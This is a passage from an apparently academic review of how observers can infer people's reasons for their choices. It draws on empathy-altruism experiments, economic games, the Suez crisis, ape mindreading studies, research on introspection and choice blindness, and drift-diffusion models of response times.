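The escape experiments count against the selfish explanation only if participants expected to feel better once they had left. Few people would expect that after leaving their own mother in distress. If empathy makes people expect to keep worrying, a selfish person who feels it will help even when leaving is easy, and the two hypotheses again predict the same choices. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying whether participants expected to keep thinking about the person in need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that empathy was associated with helping even when participants thought they could easily stop thinking about the person.

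Critics also proposed that people help because they fear disapproval, and that they expect more of it when they have felt empathy. Fultz and colleagues tested this in 1986 with notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. They asked some participants to imagine how Janet felt and others to concentrate on her writing technique, then invited each participant to spend time with her. In the secret condition, the notes and replies travelled in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn that anyone had been asked. Even in this condition, participants who had imagined her feelings offered more time than those who had concentrated on her technique.

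But in a much larger, preregistered replication of one of the experiments, participants who had imagined Janet's feelings did not volunteer significantly more than other participants. Volunteering also did not differ between the secret and public conditions. The replication somewhat weakens the evidence for altruism, but it gives little support to the rival explanation, since fear of disapproval should have made people volunteer more in public.

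Someone who has no audience may still want to avoid guilt. Batson and his colleagues reasoned that people who help for this reason will stop if they get a good excuse, and in 1988 they reported three experiments that supplied one:

- Participants saw a pledge form on which either five or two of the seven people asked before them had agreed to help.
- Participants chose between a task that won them raffle tickets and one that spared someone else electric shocks. Some learned that most people preferred the kind of puzzle in the raffle task, which gave them an innocent reason to choose it.
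- Participants who volunteered to take another person's shocks first had to pass a test, which some of them believed most people failed.

Volunteers who felt guilty could offer to help and then avoid helping by not trying on the test. Participants who felt little empathy did worse when they thought the test was hard, but those who felt a lot of empathy did better. In the other two experiments too, having an excuse did not reduce helping among people who felt empathy.

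Helpers might also be looking forward to a reward, such as praise or pride. If so, they should be disappointed if chance solves the problem before they can. Batson's team told some participants that the person they were about to help no longer faced any shocks. Participants who felt empathy were as pleased by this as by helping, which suggests that they cared more about the outcome than about their own part in it.

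But the reward may have been the pleasure of seeing someone's life improve, however it came about. To test this, the researchers told participants that the person in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of marked improvement by the time of a second interview. Participants then chose between hearing that interview and hearing one with someone else. People who wanted to share in good news should have chosen the second interview more often as the chance of improvement rose. Those who felt empathy chose it more often than those who did not, but they did not choose it more often when the chance was higher.

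Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed another explanation in 1987. They argued that empathy makes people sad and that people have learned that helping cheers them up. In one experiment, they gave participants a dummy drug and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so participants would not expect helping to improve it. Participants who felt empathy then helped less. Batson and Shaw object that the procedure may have distracted participants from the victim. They prefer to promise participants something that will cheer them up whether or not they help, because a person who only wants a better mood then has no need to help. Mark Schaller and Cialdini found weak support for the mood explanation with this design, and Batson's team found none in two experiments of its own.

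Ten years later, Cialdini and colleagues argued that people help those with whom they feel "oneness", and that empathy plays no causal role. They measured oneness by asking participants to choose among pairs of increasingly overlapping circles, and to rate how far they would use the word "we". If helpers really took the other person to be themselves, helping would be selfish, like saving for your own old age. But feeling close to someone does not mean believing that you are that person, an objection made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Batson's team replied with two experiments that corrected what it saw as flaws in Cialdini's, and empathy again predicted helping. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) also confirmed the link between empathy and helping, in a study with 680 participants and predictions registered in advance, but they did not establish the motive for helping.

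Batson and Shaw argue for altruism by ruling out rival explanations, which works only if they have considered every rival. The encyclopedia entry adds that participants may fear God will punish them for ignoring someone they pity. Nobody has systematically tested this explanation, and sealed envelopes would not remove the fear, because an omniscient God would still know what participants chose. Most of the experiments also rule out only one selfish motive at a time, so a critic can suggest that participants acted on another. But this would require different selfish motives in different experiments, whereas concern for the victim explains the results of nearly all of them. The evidence therefore favours altruism fairly strongly, though less strongly than Batson and Shaw believed. Some researchers have since turned to brain activity for further evidence.

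### Unread payoffs and closed doors

Economists found more reason to doubt people's generosity when they let people avoid the situation that calls for it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang reported the best-known case in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In their basic game, one person chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for an anonymous partner, or $5 for each. Of 19 choosers, 74% took the equal division.

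In another version, choosers knew that they would get $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but not what the partner would get. The partner's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as in the basic game or swapped, in which case the $6 option was better for both. A chooser could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost.

Anyone who cares how the partner fares should click to see the hidden payoffs, but 44% of the 32 choosers did not. When the hidden payoffs were those of the basic game, only 38% of choosers took the equal division. In the basic game itself, 26% had chosen selfishly. If the two groups were alike, at least 18% of people (44% minus 26%) would have shared equally when they knew the payoffs but preferred not to know them. These people seem to share less because they want the partner to do well than because they are reluctant to be knowingly unfair.

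Some participants who didn't see the payoffs may just not have bothered to click. Zachary Grossman found in 2014 that fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose whether to see them. Still, when Linh Vu and colleagues combined data from more than 6,000 participants across many such experiments in 2023, they found that about 40% chose not to learn how their decision would affect someone else.

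Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) gave people a chance to avoid a real charity collector. Their fundraisers went door to door in the suburbs of Chicago. Some households had received a flyer the day before that gave the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers included a "do not disturb" box to tick. Someone who likes giving has a reason to be home then, while someone who gives only because refusing a person on the doorstep is unpleasant has a reason to be out or to tick the box.

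The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When the flyer included the box, donations fell by 28% to 42%. Most of the decrease was in gifts under $10, which suggests that many small gifts came from social pressure and that larger ones more often came from people who wanted to give. DellaVigna and colleagues also fitted a model of both motives to the data and estimated that saying no felt as bad as losing $3.80 for a local charity and $1.40 for one in another state.

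A household may tick the box because it dislikes any interruption, so avoiding the collector does not by itself show that the household would have given under pressure. The fall in donations is better evidence, because it shows that some people who would have given at the door chose not to be asked. They may still care about the charity. Someone may be glad to give $20 a year to a children's hospital and still resent being asked for another $5.

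### What other people expect, know and do

In all these experiments, researchers changed a person's options or information. An observer can also learn about someone's reasons from the people nearby. Dietrich and List quote the economist John Harsanyi, who wrote in 1955 that people indicate how much they value a situation by expressing satisfaction or dissatisfaction as well as by choosing. If the host hands our guest the largest apple, a polite guest can accept it with pleasure, while a guest who thinks it is overripe may look dismayed. A polite guest and a guest seeking approval are harder to tell apart this way, because both would be happy to get the apple.

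Politeness can explain the guest's choice only if the guest's circle has a rule against taking the largest apple, or the guest believes it does. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) measure such rules by describing a situation to a group of people and asking them to rate each possible action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. Participants earn money if their rating matches the one most others in the group gave, so they have a reason to report what they think people generally find acceptable, whatever their own opinion.

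Krupka and Weber applied the method to two games that lead to the same possible divisions of $10. In one, a player starts with all the money and can give some away. In the other, both players start with $5, and one of them can give money or take it. Raters thought taking the other player's $5 was worse than giving nothing in the first game, although both leave the other player with nothing. A different group then played the games for real, and those who could take money left the other player with more on average. Someone who cares only about how the money ends up divided, whether greedy or generous, should choose the same division in both games. The difference is therefore evidence that players were responding to a norm.

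If people from the dinner guest's circle rated taking the largest apple as perfectly appropriate, politeness would become a less likely explanation. So would approval-seeking, because the guest would have little reason to expect disapproval. The ratings therefore help distinguish these two explanations from the belief about ripeness, but not from each other.

People's choices can depend more on what others do than on what others think is right. Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao (2009) told people who were about to divide some money how others had behaved in the same position and what others thought was right. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow the behaviour. So a guest who passes over the largest apple after seeing everyone else do so may be copying them. An observer who watched only the guest would miss this fourth explanation.

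To separate politeness from approval-seeking, an observer needs to vary what others can find out. James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim (2009) did this in an experiment where one person divided $20 with another, but a computer sometimes replaced that division with its own. The recipient learned only the final division. If the computer sometimes gave the recipient nothing, a person could also give nothing without the recipient being able to tell who had chosen it. Andreoni and Bernheim varied how often the computer intervened, and more frequent intervention better concealed the person's choice.

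As the probability rose, more people gave nothing and fewer divided the money equally. Andreoni and Bernheim then changed the low amount that the computer might impose from $0 to $1, and many people gave exactly $1. This is hard to explain without a concern for appearances, because someone who wanted only money would have kept the extra dollar, and someone who wanted only a fair result would still have given $10. Some people kept dividing the money equally even when they could have hidden a selfish choice. They may have wanted fairness for its own sake or wanted to think well of themselves. Changing what other people can see cannot separate these motives, because people always know what they themselves chose.

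### Records, roles and testimony

Scholars of international relations usually can't rerun a decision with a different audience. O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why did they do that?*, starts from the fact that nobody can introspect another person's reasons, and distinguishes three responses. Scholars can assume a possible reason and explain the behaviour in terms of it, look for an explanation at some level other than the individual's reasons, or gather empirical evidence about the reasons themselves. Only the third can help when a leader's conduct fits several reasons, and the evidence often consists of records, knowledge of people's roles, and testimony.

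The Suez crisis illustrates what new choices and evidence from the social setting can each add. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October 1956, and Britain and France then intervened, supposedly to separate the two armies and protect the Suez Canal. Their conduct fitted that reason, but also a wish to regain control of the canal, which President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt had nationalised in July. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that Britain had not known about Israel's attack in advance. But on 24 October, representatives of the three countries had signed a secret protocol at Sèvres, near Paris, that set out the attack and the intervention. Eden tried to have every copy destroyed, but an Israeli one survived. Britain and France would almost certainly not have signed such a document if they had been reacting to a surprise, but they could be expected to if they wanted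 a pretext.

The protocol does not show why each government wanted to act, but people's roles offer some guidance. French ministers were fighting a rebellion in Algeria that Nasser supported, so they had a reason to weaken him that their British colleagues lacked. A role can be especially informative when someone acts against it. Harold Macmillan, as Britain's finance minister, had strong official reasons to worry about the cost, yet he was among the operation's keenest supporters. His office cannot explain that support, so conviction or ambition probably does. When the pound came under pressure, he urged his colleagues to stop, as one would expect of a finance minister.

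Eden's statement to Parliament shows why testimony needs checking. Anthony Nutting, a minister who resigned over Suez, described the secret agreement in a 1967 book. He had his own conduct to justify, so his word alone might not have been enough evidence, but the surviving protocol supports his account.

### Apes that read minds or behaviour

Defenders of a rival explanation can often adjust it after it fails a test, as Batson's critics did several times. Psychologists have argued for decades about how seriously to take such adjustments in studies of great apes, which cannot say what they are thinking.

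In an experiment that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee could see two pieces of food, while a barrier hid one of them from a dominant rival. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for the hidden piece. It may have understood what its rival could see, but Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that it may only have followed a rule about behaviour, such as "avoid food that a dominant animal has been facing". In a later test by Hare's team, low-ranking animals were bolder when the dominant animal had not watched the experimenters hide the food. A slightly different rule, "avoid food if a dominant animal was present when someone put it there", would also explain this result.

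Povinelli and Vonk held that no experiment of this type could settle the question. An ape that reasons about what others see must infer this from their posture, their position and what is in the way, so a rule that links the same cues directly to a prediction will always produce the same behaviour. Their objection gives a way to construct, for any mindreading explanation, a rival that predicts the same choices, which makes it stronger than a criticism of one badly designed study.

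They also suggested a solution, which resembles an earlier proposal by Cecilia Heyes. An ape first tries on two pairs of goggles of different colours and finds that it can see through only one of them. It then meets someone wearing one of the pairs. The ape has never seen how others behave in these goggles, so it cannot have learned a rule about their behaviour. It can predict what the wearer will do only from its own experience of wearing the goggles.

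Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) ran a version of this test with chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. They replaced the goggles with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had learned up close that they could see through it, and others that they could not. All the apes then watched a film in which a person saw an object in one of two places and went behind a barrier that looked the same. While the person was behind it, someone in an ape costume took the object away. An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked as the person came back to search.

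Apes that had found the barrier opaque, but not those that had found it transparent, tended to look towards the place where the person had last seen the object, as if they expected the person to search there by mistake. Both groups watched the same behaviour on film, so a rule about the visible behaviour alone cannot explain the difference.

A more elaborate rule can explain the apes' choices. The philosopher Robert Lurz had argued that an ape might learn from its own experience which materials block a straight line between a face and an object. It could then expect others to search for an object where they last had a clear line to it, without understanding that others see or believe anything.

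Defenders of mindreading reply, with good reason, that an explanation gets less support from a result if its supporters adjusted it to fit than if they predicted the result in advance. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between mindreading and behaviour-reading, and thinks ten behavioural rules are equally plausible. If mindreading and only one of the rules predict the result, the odds become ten to one for mindreading. The surviving rule fits the result perfectly, but the observer initially gave it only a tenth of the credence they gave mindreading.

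The argument depends on how plausible the surviving rule was beforehand, not on when someone thought of it. If the observer had given Lurz's rule half the credence of behaviour-reading, the odds would be only two to one. Lurz also published his argument years before Kano's experiment, so critics cannot dismiss his rule as an excuse invented after the result. Supporters of mindreading have made adjustments too. When chimpanzees failed several earlier false-belief tests, many researchers said the tasks were too demanding. Results from anticipatory-looking tests can also be fragile, since several attempts to replicate them with young children have failed.

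Kano's result therefore favours mindreading over most behavioural rules, but does little to separate mindreading from Lurz's rule. Lurz proposed tests with misleading appearances to separate the two. Suppose an ape has learned that a lens makes a small grape look large. It then watches a competitor who can see the small grape only through the lens and a medium-sized grape without it. The competitor has a clear line of sight to both. An ape that considers how the grapes look to the competitor has a reason to expect it to choose the small one, but an ape that follows Lurz's rule doesn't.

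## What people say about their reasons

Apes cannot explain their choices, but an observer can ask the dinner guest why they took the medium apple. Suppose the guest answers, "It would have been rude to take the biggest." This is a verbal report, a statement by an agent about its own reasons or thinking. The answer favours politeness over a rival explanation only if the guest would probably have said something else if that rival explanation were true.

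A guest who leaves the large apple can accurately report why only if they have access to whatever produced the choice. A guest without access has to rely on something else, such as a general idea of why people leave large apples, and might give the same answer whatever the real motive was. The guest must also be willing to state the motive. A guest who wanted the host's approval would spoil the effect by saying so, and might claim politeness instead.

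Suppose, using invented figures, that a polite guest gives the answer about rudeness 90% of the time and an approval-seeker gives it 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2 in favour of politeness. Now suppose the guest says, "I wanted you to think well of me." If an approval-seeker admits this 10% of the time and a polite guest says it 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 20 in favour of approval-seeking. An embarrassing answer can therefore be much better evidence than a flattering one, though observers will hear it less often.

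### The stockings on the right

The best-known argument that people lack access to their own reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers, they asked passers-by in shops which of four items of clothing was the best quality. In one study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured the item furthest to the right, and they chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected them when the interviewer asked directly.

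Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by applying a theory about what usually causes such choices, rather than by observing the process behind them. Few people think stockings seem better when they lie on the right, so nobody gives that as a reason. On this view, such a report is correct only when the speaker's theory happens to fit the case.

In another of their studies, which supports this more directly, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the passage as part of the scene said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the passage only afterwards predicted almost the same effect.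 The students who read it as part of the scene seem to have known no more about its effect than those who were guessing.

Nisbett and Wilson pointed out several weaknesses in their own studies. The shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish, and the readers may have said what they thought the researchers expected. Position may also have been only one cause among several, so a shopper could have been right that something else mattered more. And Nisbett and Wilson had looked for situations in which people would be wrong about their reasons, so we cannot infer from their results how often people are wrong in general.

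In a 2014 review of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks objected to the question about position. Shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right and compared each pair with the best so far. If they switched whenever the new pair seemed at least as good, many would end up on the right. Position then mattered only because it set the order of comparison, so a shopper who denied choosing by position was describing her thinking correctly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is about.

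If this objection is right, a shopper could correctly say that the last pair seemed better, but not that it seemed better because the knit was finer, since the knit was the same.

Newell and Shanks also argued that vague questions often lead researchers to underestimate what people know. In one gambling task, players draw cards from four decks, two of which offer big wins but lose money overall. Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that players began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why. But when Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more detailed questions in 2004, players who were choosing well could usually say which decks were better.

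### Reasons for a choice they did not make

The stocking study shows a bias in the group but not which shoppers it affected, since some would have picked the rightmost pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who misreport their reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, one pair at a time, and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

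Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including those they identified later. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but they missed swaps between similar-looking faces no more often than swaps between dissimilar ones. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

The researchers then compared the reasons participants gave for swapped and unswapped photographs. Both sets were about equally long, detailed, emotional and confident. Some participants praised a feature that only the face in their hand had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. If these participants were sincere, they were confabulating, which means giving a false account of one's own reasons while believing it. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice,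 such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Many remarks would have suited either face.

The experiment shows that people can give reasons for a choice they did not make, but not that they invent all their reasons. Someone who looks at the photograph to recall what attracted them will go wrong after a swap. In ordinary life the same habit is fairly safe, because the thing in front of us is usually the thing we chose. Johansson and colleagues mention the more radical reading, that confabulation is the norm. The similarity between the reasons people gave with and without a swap doesn't establish this, because invented reasons can resemble true ones. The similarity does suggest that a listener cannot recognise a true report by its confidence or detail.

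Some participants may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this on a computer instead of with a card trick. Their 41 participants chose between colour photographs and pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, when shown a sheet of all the pairs, they identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures, a sign of surprise, whether or not they said anything. Of the ten participants who never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen.

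A participant who knowingly plays along is not confabulating, so these results weaken the usual interpretation of choice blindness, but they do not overturn it. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. They may have missed the rest or forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not carry over fully to experiments with real cards, where people have less reason to suspect a computer error. Some participants, especially when unsure, may also have changed their minds on seeing the other picture, in which case their reasons would be true of their new preference but not of their original choice.

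### Asking sooner, and asking how

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980 that the accuracy of a report depends on how and when a researcher asks for it. They recommended asking people to say aloud whatever passes through their minds during a task, without explaining their thoughts. People can say what they are currently thinking about, but to explain a finished choice they must remember their thoughts and may guess at what they have forgotten.

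What people say while solving a problem can help show how they solved it. For example, one person might multiply 24 by 36 by adding 20 times 36 (720) and 4 times 36 (144), while another takes 25 times 36, which is 900, and subtracts 36. Both get 864, so the answer alone does not show which method someone used. If someone mutters "nine hundred" while working it out, that is strong evidence that they used the second method.

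Talking could itself change how people think. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies and found that simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed, though it tended to slow them down. Asking people to explain their thinking as they worked did change their performance, often for the better.

Thinking aloud works less well for quick or habitual choices, in which little may pass through the mind. It also works less well at a dinner party than in a laboratory, because a guest who had to voice every thought about the apples in front of the host would have an added reason to be polite.

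Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried to improve reports given after the choice. They repeated the choice-blindness experiment with 30 students, using three swaps each. After one of the swaps, the interviewer laid the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes leading the student back through the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked questions such as what the student had looked at first and what had happened just before the decision, but never asked "why". Students detected 80% of these swaps, either when they then turned the photograph over or when the interviewer questioned them at the end of the experiment. Without the guided interview, they detected 33%.

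The interviewer knew which photographs were swapped and might have given this away, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces. A more basic limitation is that students could detect a swap by remembering which face they chose, without knowing why they chose it. Half an hour spent recalling a face should make it easier to recognise, even for someone with no insight into what made it attractive. The interviews also produced much fuller descriptions of how students had chosen, about 2,900 words on average against about 200, but the experiment provided no independent way to check them.

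### Checking reports against choices

To measure how accurately people report their reasons, researchers need a standard other than the report itself. One approach is to have people make many choices. Researchers then estimate from these choices how much each feature counted, and compare the estimates with what people say.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices, using a computer model that allowed for shortcuts such as judging by a single attribute. The correlation between each participant's stated and estimated weights averaged 0.80 in one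 study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a study of films. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell exactly in line, and 0 that they were unrelated. About half the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

People were less accurate in describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their whole method, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

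People could report their reasons accurately without introspection, by looking back over their choices and inferring what they must have cared about. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants evidently knew something that observers could not get from the choices and common knowledge. It might have been a theory about themselves, such as "I hate small flats". If so, one might expect participants with more experience of choosing homes or films to do better, but they did not.

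Other studies have found less self-knowledge. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people make 14 choices among hypothetical high schools described by seven attributes, then say what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across four studies, the average correlations between people's stated weights and the weights estimated from their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. In the first study, the average correlation was 0.52, compared with 0.79 for simulated people who chose exactly by their stated weights. Noise in the method therefore explains only part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

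These figures are not directly comparable with those for homes. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person's stated weights followed that person's own estimated weights across attributes. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute separately, whether people who said it mattered more to them gave it more weight. If everyone cares a lot about graduation rates and little about test participation, and says so, the first measure will be high even if nobody can tell whether they care more than other people do. Morris and colleagues had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

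In a student thesis, Farber (2026) found that only 12.9% of 471 people correctly named which of nine attributes had most influenced their food choices. Guessing would give about 11%. But Farber estimated the weights of all nine attributes from only 27 choices per person, so the low figure may be due as much to errors in those estimates as to errors in people's reports.

*Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (2026) compared people's stated reasons with their behaviour. Its 2,010 participants played games in which they could pay to reduce another player's earnings. People do this for different reasons, such as enforcing a norm, making earnings equal or getting ahead. Participants' stated reasons generally matched the strategy that best fitted their behaviour, though the strength of the match varied and was uncertain for some strategies.

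All these studies can check people's reports only against their choices. Suppose one tenant wants a large flat for her piano and another wants one to impress visitors. If both tenants' choices give size a weight of 0.6 and both report that weight, the method will count both reports as accurate, but it will not test what either tenant says about the piano or the visitors. Trusting them on that means assuming that people who report accurately on what researchers can check are also fairly accurate on what researchers cannot check. This is reasonable for similar questions, but riskier when the unchecked answer is more embarrassing than the checked one.

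### What people care about, and what made them care

Dietrich and List suggest that people can report which properties they care about better than they can report how the context made them care. For example, Coco, who cares about the size of fruit only when he smells chocolate, could truthfully say that he took the banana because it was big, without knowing that the smell had made him hungry.

In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold and intolerant in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The second group denied that disliking the teacher had affected their opinion of his accent, and said that the accent had made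 them dislike him. They were wrong about why the accent irritated them, though they presumably knew that it did.

The accurate reports about homes support the suggestion that people know what matters to them. However, those participants saw all the attributes in a table, and Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected accurate reports when an influence is conspicuous and plausible. The readers of *Rabbit, Run* were wrong about whether a passage had moved them, which is a simpler matter than where their concerns came from. So people probably know what matters to them better than they know why it matters, but their reports of what matters are not always reliable.

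A direct test would ask people for both kinds of report about the same choices. Morris and colleagues propose altering people's choices with subtle visual cues and then seeing whether they can report how their decision process changed. If a cue makes kitchens count for more, a participant may correctly report the new weight without knowing that the cue was responsible, which would support Dietrich and List.

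### Lies, flattering answers and honest mistakes

A guest's report about the apples may be misleading in several ways. A guest who knows that the motive was approval and denies it is lying. A guest who has mixed motives but mentions only the nicest is practicing self-presentation, which means managing the impression the answer makes, perhaps without saying anything untrue. A guest who sincerely but wrongly cites politeness is confabulating.

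The best remedy for lies is evidence that the speaker does not control, such as the surviving copy of the Sèvres protocol, which contradicted Eden's account of Suez. Removing the reason to lie also helps. In one technique, which grew out of work by the statistician Stanley Warner in 1965, each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal anyone's true answer. If 60% of a large group say "yes", about 50% of the group did so because their coin landed heads. The other 10% are a fifth of those who answered truthfully, so the true answer is "yes" for about 20% of the whole group. The method can estimate how many guests seek approval, but it cannot show whether a particular guest does.

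Asking in private also eases the pressure to give a reason that looks good, as does wording the question so that every answer is respectable. On the way home, a friend might say to the guest, "Some people leave the big ones to be polite and some because they're often overripe. What about you?" Asking about each possible motive separately helps too, since a guest who names one good reason may feel no need to mention another.

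Promising secrecy does not prevent confabulation, because the speaker sincerely believes the false reason. Researchers can ask sooner after the choice, ask what happened instead of why, and accept "I don't know" as an answer, since pressing for a reason may only produce a more convincing story. They can also change the supposed cause and see whether the choice changes, for example by moving the stockings to test whether position affects which pair people choose. Some sincere mistakes also flatter the speaker. The review *Self-Knowledge* distinguishes between people who keep unwelcome facts from themselves and people who have no access to the mental processes involved. A promise of secrecy will not reveal what people have hidden from themselves.

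An observer who suspects that a report is false can sometimes find out why by changing the conditions under which the guest speaks. If the guest tells the host that the reason was politeness but admits in an anonymous questionnaire to wanting approval, the first answer was probably a lie or self-presentation. If the guest cites politeness both times but takes the largest apple whenever nobody will know, confabulation becomes more likely, though the guest may just not trust the questionnaire.

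## Response times, attention and brain activity

Someone who explains a choice afterwards may misremember it, guess or lie. Process data, such as response times, eye movements and brain activity, avoid these problems because researchers collect them while the person is choosing. But a response time of two seconds means little by itself, so researchers need a model of how people choose before they can use it to compare explanations of the choice.

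### A head start or a preference

Suppose Dora and Emil each repeatedly face the same choice between a generous and a selfish way of dividing money with a stranger. Both choose the generous division 70% of the time. Dora leans towards generosity before she looks at the sums, and the sums do not sway her either way. Emil starts with no leaning, looks at the sums and finds the generous division somewhat better.

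The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, treats a choice as a running tally of evidence. Evidence for one option raises the tally, evidence for the other lowers it, and random noise also moves it. The person chooses when the tally reaches an upper or a lower boundary. The drift is the tally's average movement per second, and it is larger when the person likes one option much better than the other.

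Let the boundaries be 2 units apart, with the generous choice at the top, and let the noise have a variance of 1 per second. Dora's tally has no drift but starts at 1.4, which is 0.7 of the distance from bottom to top. Without drift, the probability of reaching the top first equals this fraction, 70%. Emil's tally starts in the middle and drifts upwards. For a central start, the probability is

P(generous) = 1 / (1 + e^(−va)),

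where v is the drift and a is the distance between the boundaries. A drift of about 0.42 makes va about 0.85, which also gives 70%.

| | Dora (head start) | Emil (preference) |
|---|---|---|
| Generous choices | 70% | 70% |
| Average time for a generous choice | 0.68 seconds | 0.94 seconds |
| Average time for a selfish choice | 1.21 seconds | 0.94 seconds |
| Generous choices with boundaries half as far apart | 90% | 60% |
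| Generous choices with boundaries twice as far apart | 60% | 84% |

Dora's selfish choices are slow because her tally has further to go to reach the selfish boundary. Emil's tally has the same distance to go either way, and in this model his drift affects how often he makes each choice but not their relative speed. The times exclude reading the options and pressing a key.

Dora and Emil would also react differently to a time limit. Psychologists usually assume that people in a hurry settle for less evidence, which moves the boundaries closer together. If Dora's head start stays the same size, it then takes her most of the way to the generous boundary. Emil has less time to tell the evidence from the noise, so his choices become more random.

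In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) tested these predictions with 102 people, who each made 200 choices about dividing money. In one choice, they could keep 95 units and give the other person 18, or keep 85 and give 21. They had two seconds for some choices, had to wait ten seconds before making others, and had no time limit for the rest. Under time pressure, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish. Without head starts, time pressure should have moved both groups towards choosing at random. After the ten-second wait, selfish people became less selfish, but generous people did not change significantly.

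Chen and Krajbich then estimated each person's head start from the choices without a time limit. A head start towards generosity appeared in 30 of the 46 people who were more generous under pressure than after a wait, and one towards selfishness in 40 of the other 56. Most head starts were small, with average starting points about 55% of the way towards the favoured boundary. But head starts estimated from one set of choices predicted changes in another, so the model did more than redescribe the results.

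Chen and Krajbich suggest that people identify the generous option by first glancing at their own payoffs, because in these games it always pays them less. This would explain how people can lean towards that option from the start. If so, time pressure might affect choices by changing what people look at. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* discusses an experiment on waiting for money in which people in a hurry attended more to the size of the payoffs and less to their timing. Researchers should therefore check what people looked at before they attribute an effect of time pressure to a head start.

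### Preferences from response times

Economists usually model noisy choice by supposing that the value a person puts on each option varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person takes whichever is worth more at the time. They want to know which option is worth more on average, but the person may choose that option less often. Suppose tea is worth 1 unit more to a woman than coffee on six mornings out of ten, and coffee is worth 3 units more than tea on the other four. She chooses tea 60% of the time, but coffee is worth (0.4 × 3) − (0.6 × 1) = 0.6 units more to her on average.

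Many economists exclude such cases by assuming that values vary symmetrically around their average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018; journal version 2021) shows that response times can often replace this assumption. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. The woman should therefore choose coffee quickly and tea slowly, and from this an observer could tell how strongly she favours coffee on the mornings when she chooses it.

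Their test is to set a time limit and count how often the person chose each drink within it. If tea is level or ahead at every possible time limit, then tea is worth at least as much as coffee on average. In symbols, the condition is

F_coffee(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_tea(t) for every time t,

where p is the probability of choosing tea, and F_tea(t) is the proportion of tea choices that the person makes within time t. When the condition holds, coffee is never more likely than tea to be ahead by a given amount of value, so it cannot have the higher average. The woman does not meet it, because coffee leads among her quickest choices. The test then gives no verdict, which is better than the wrong one.

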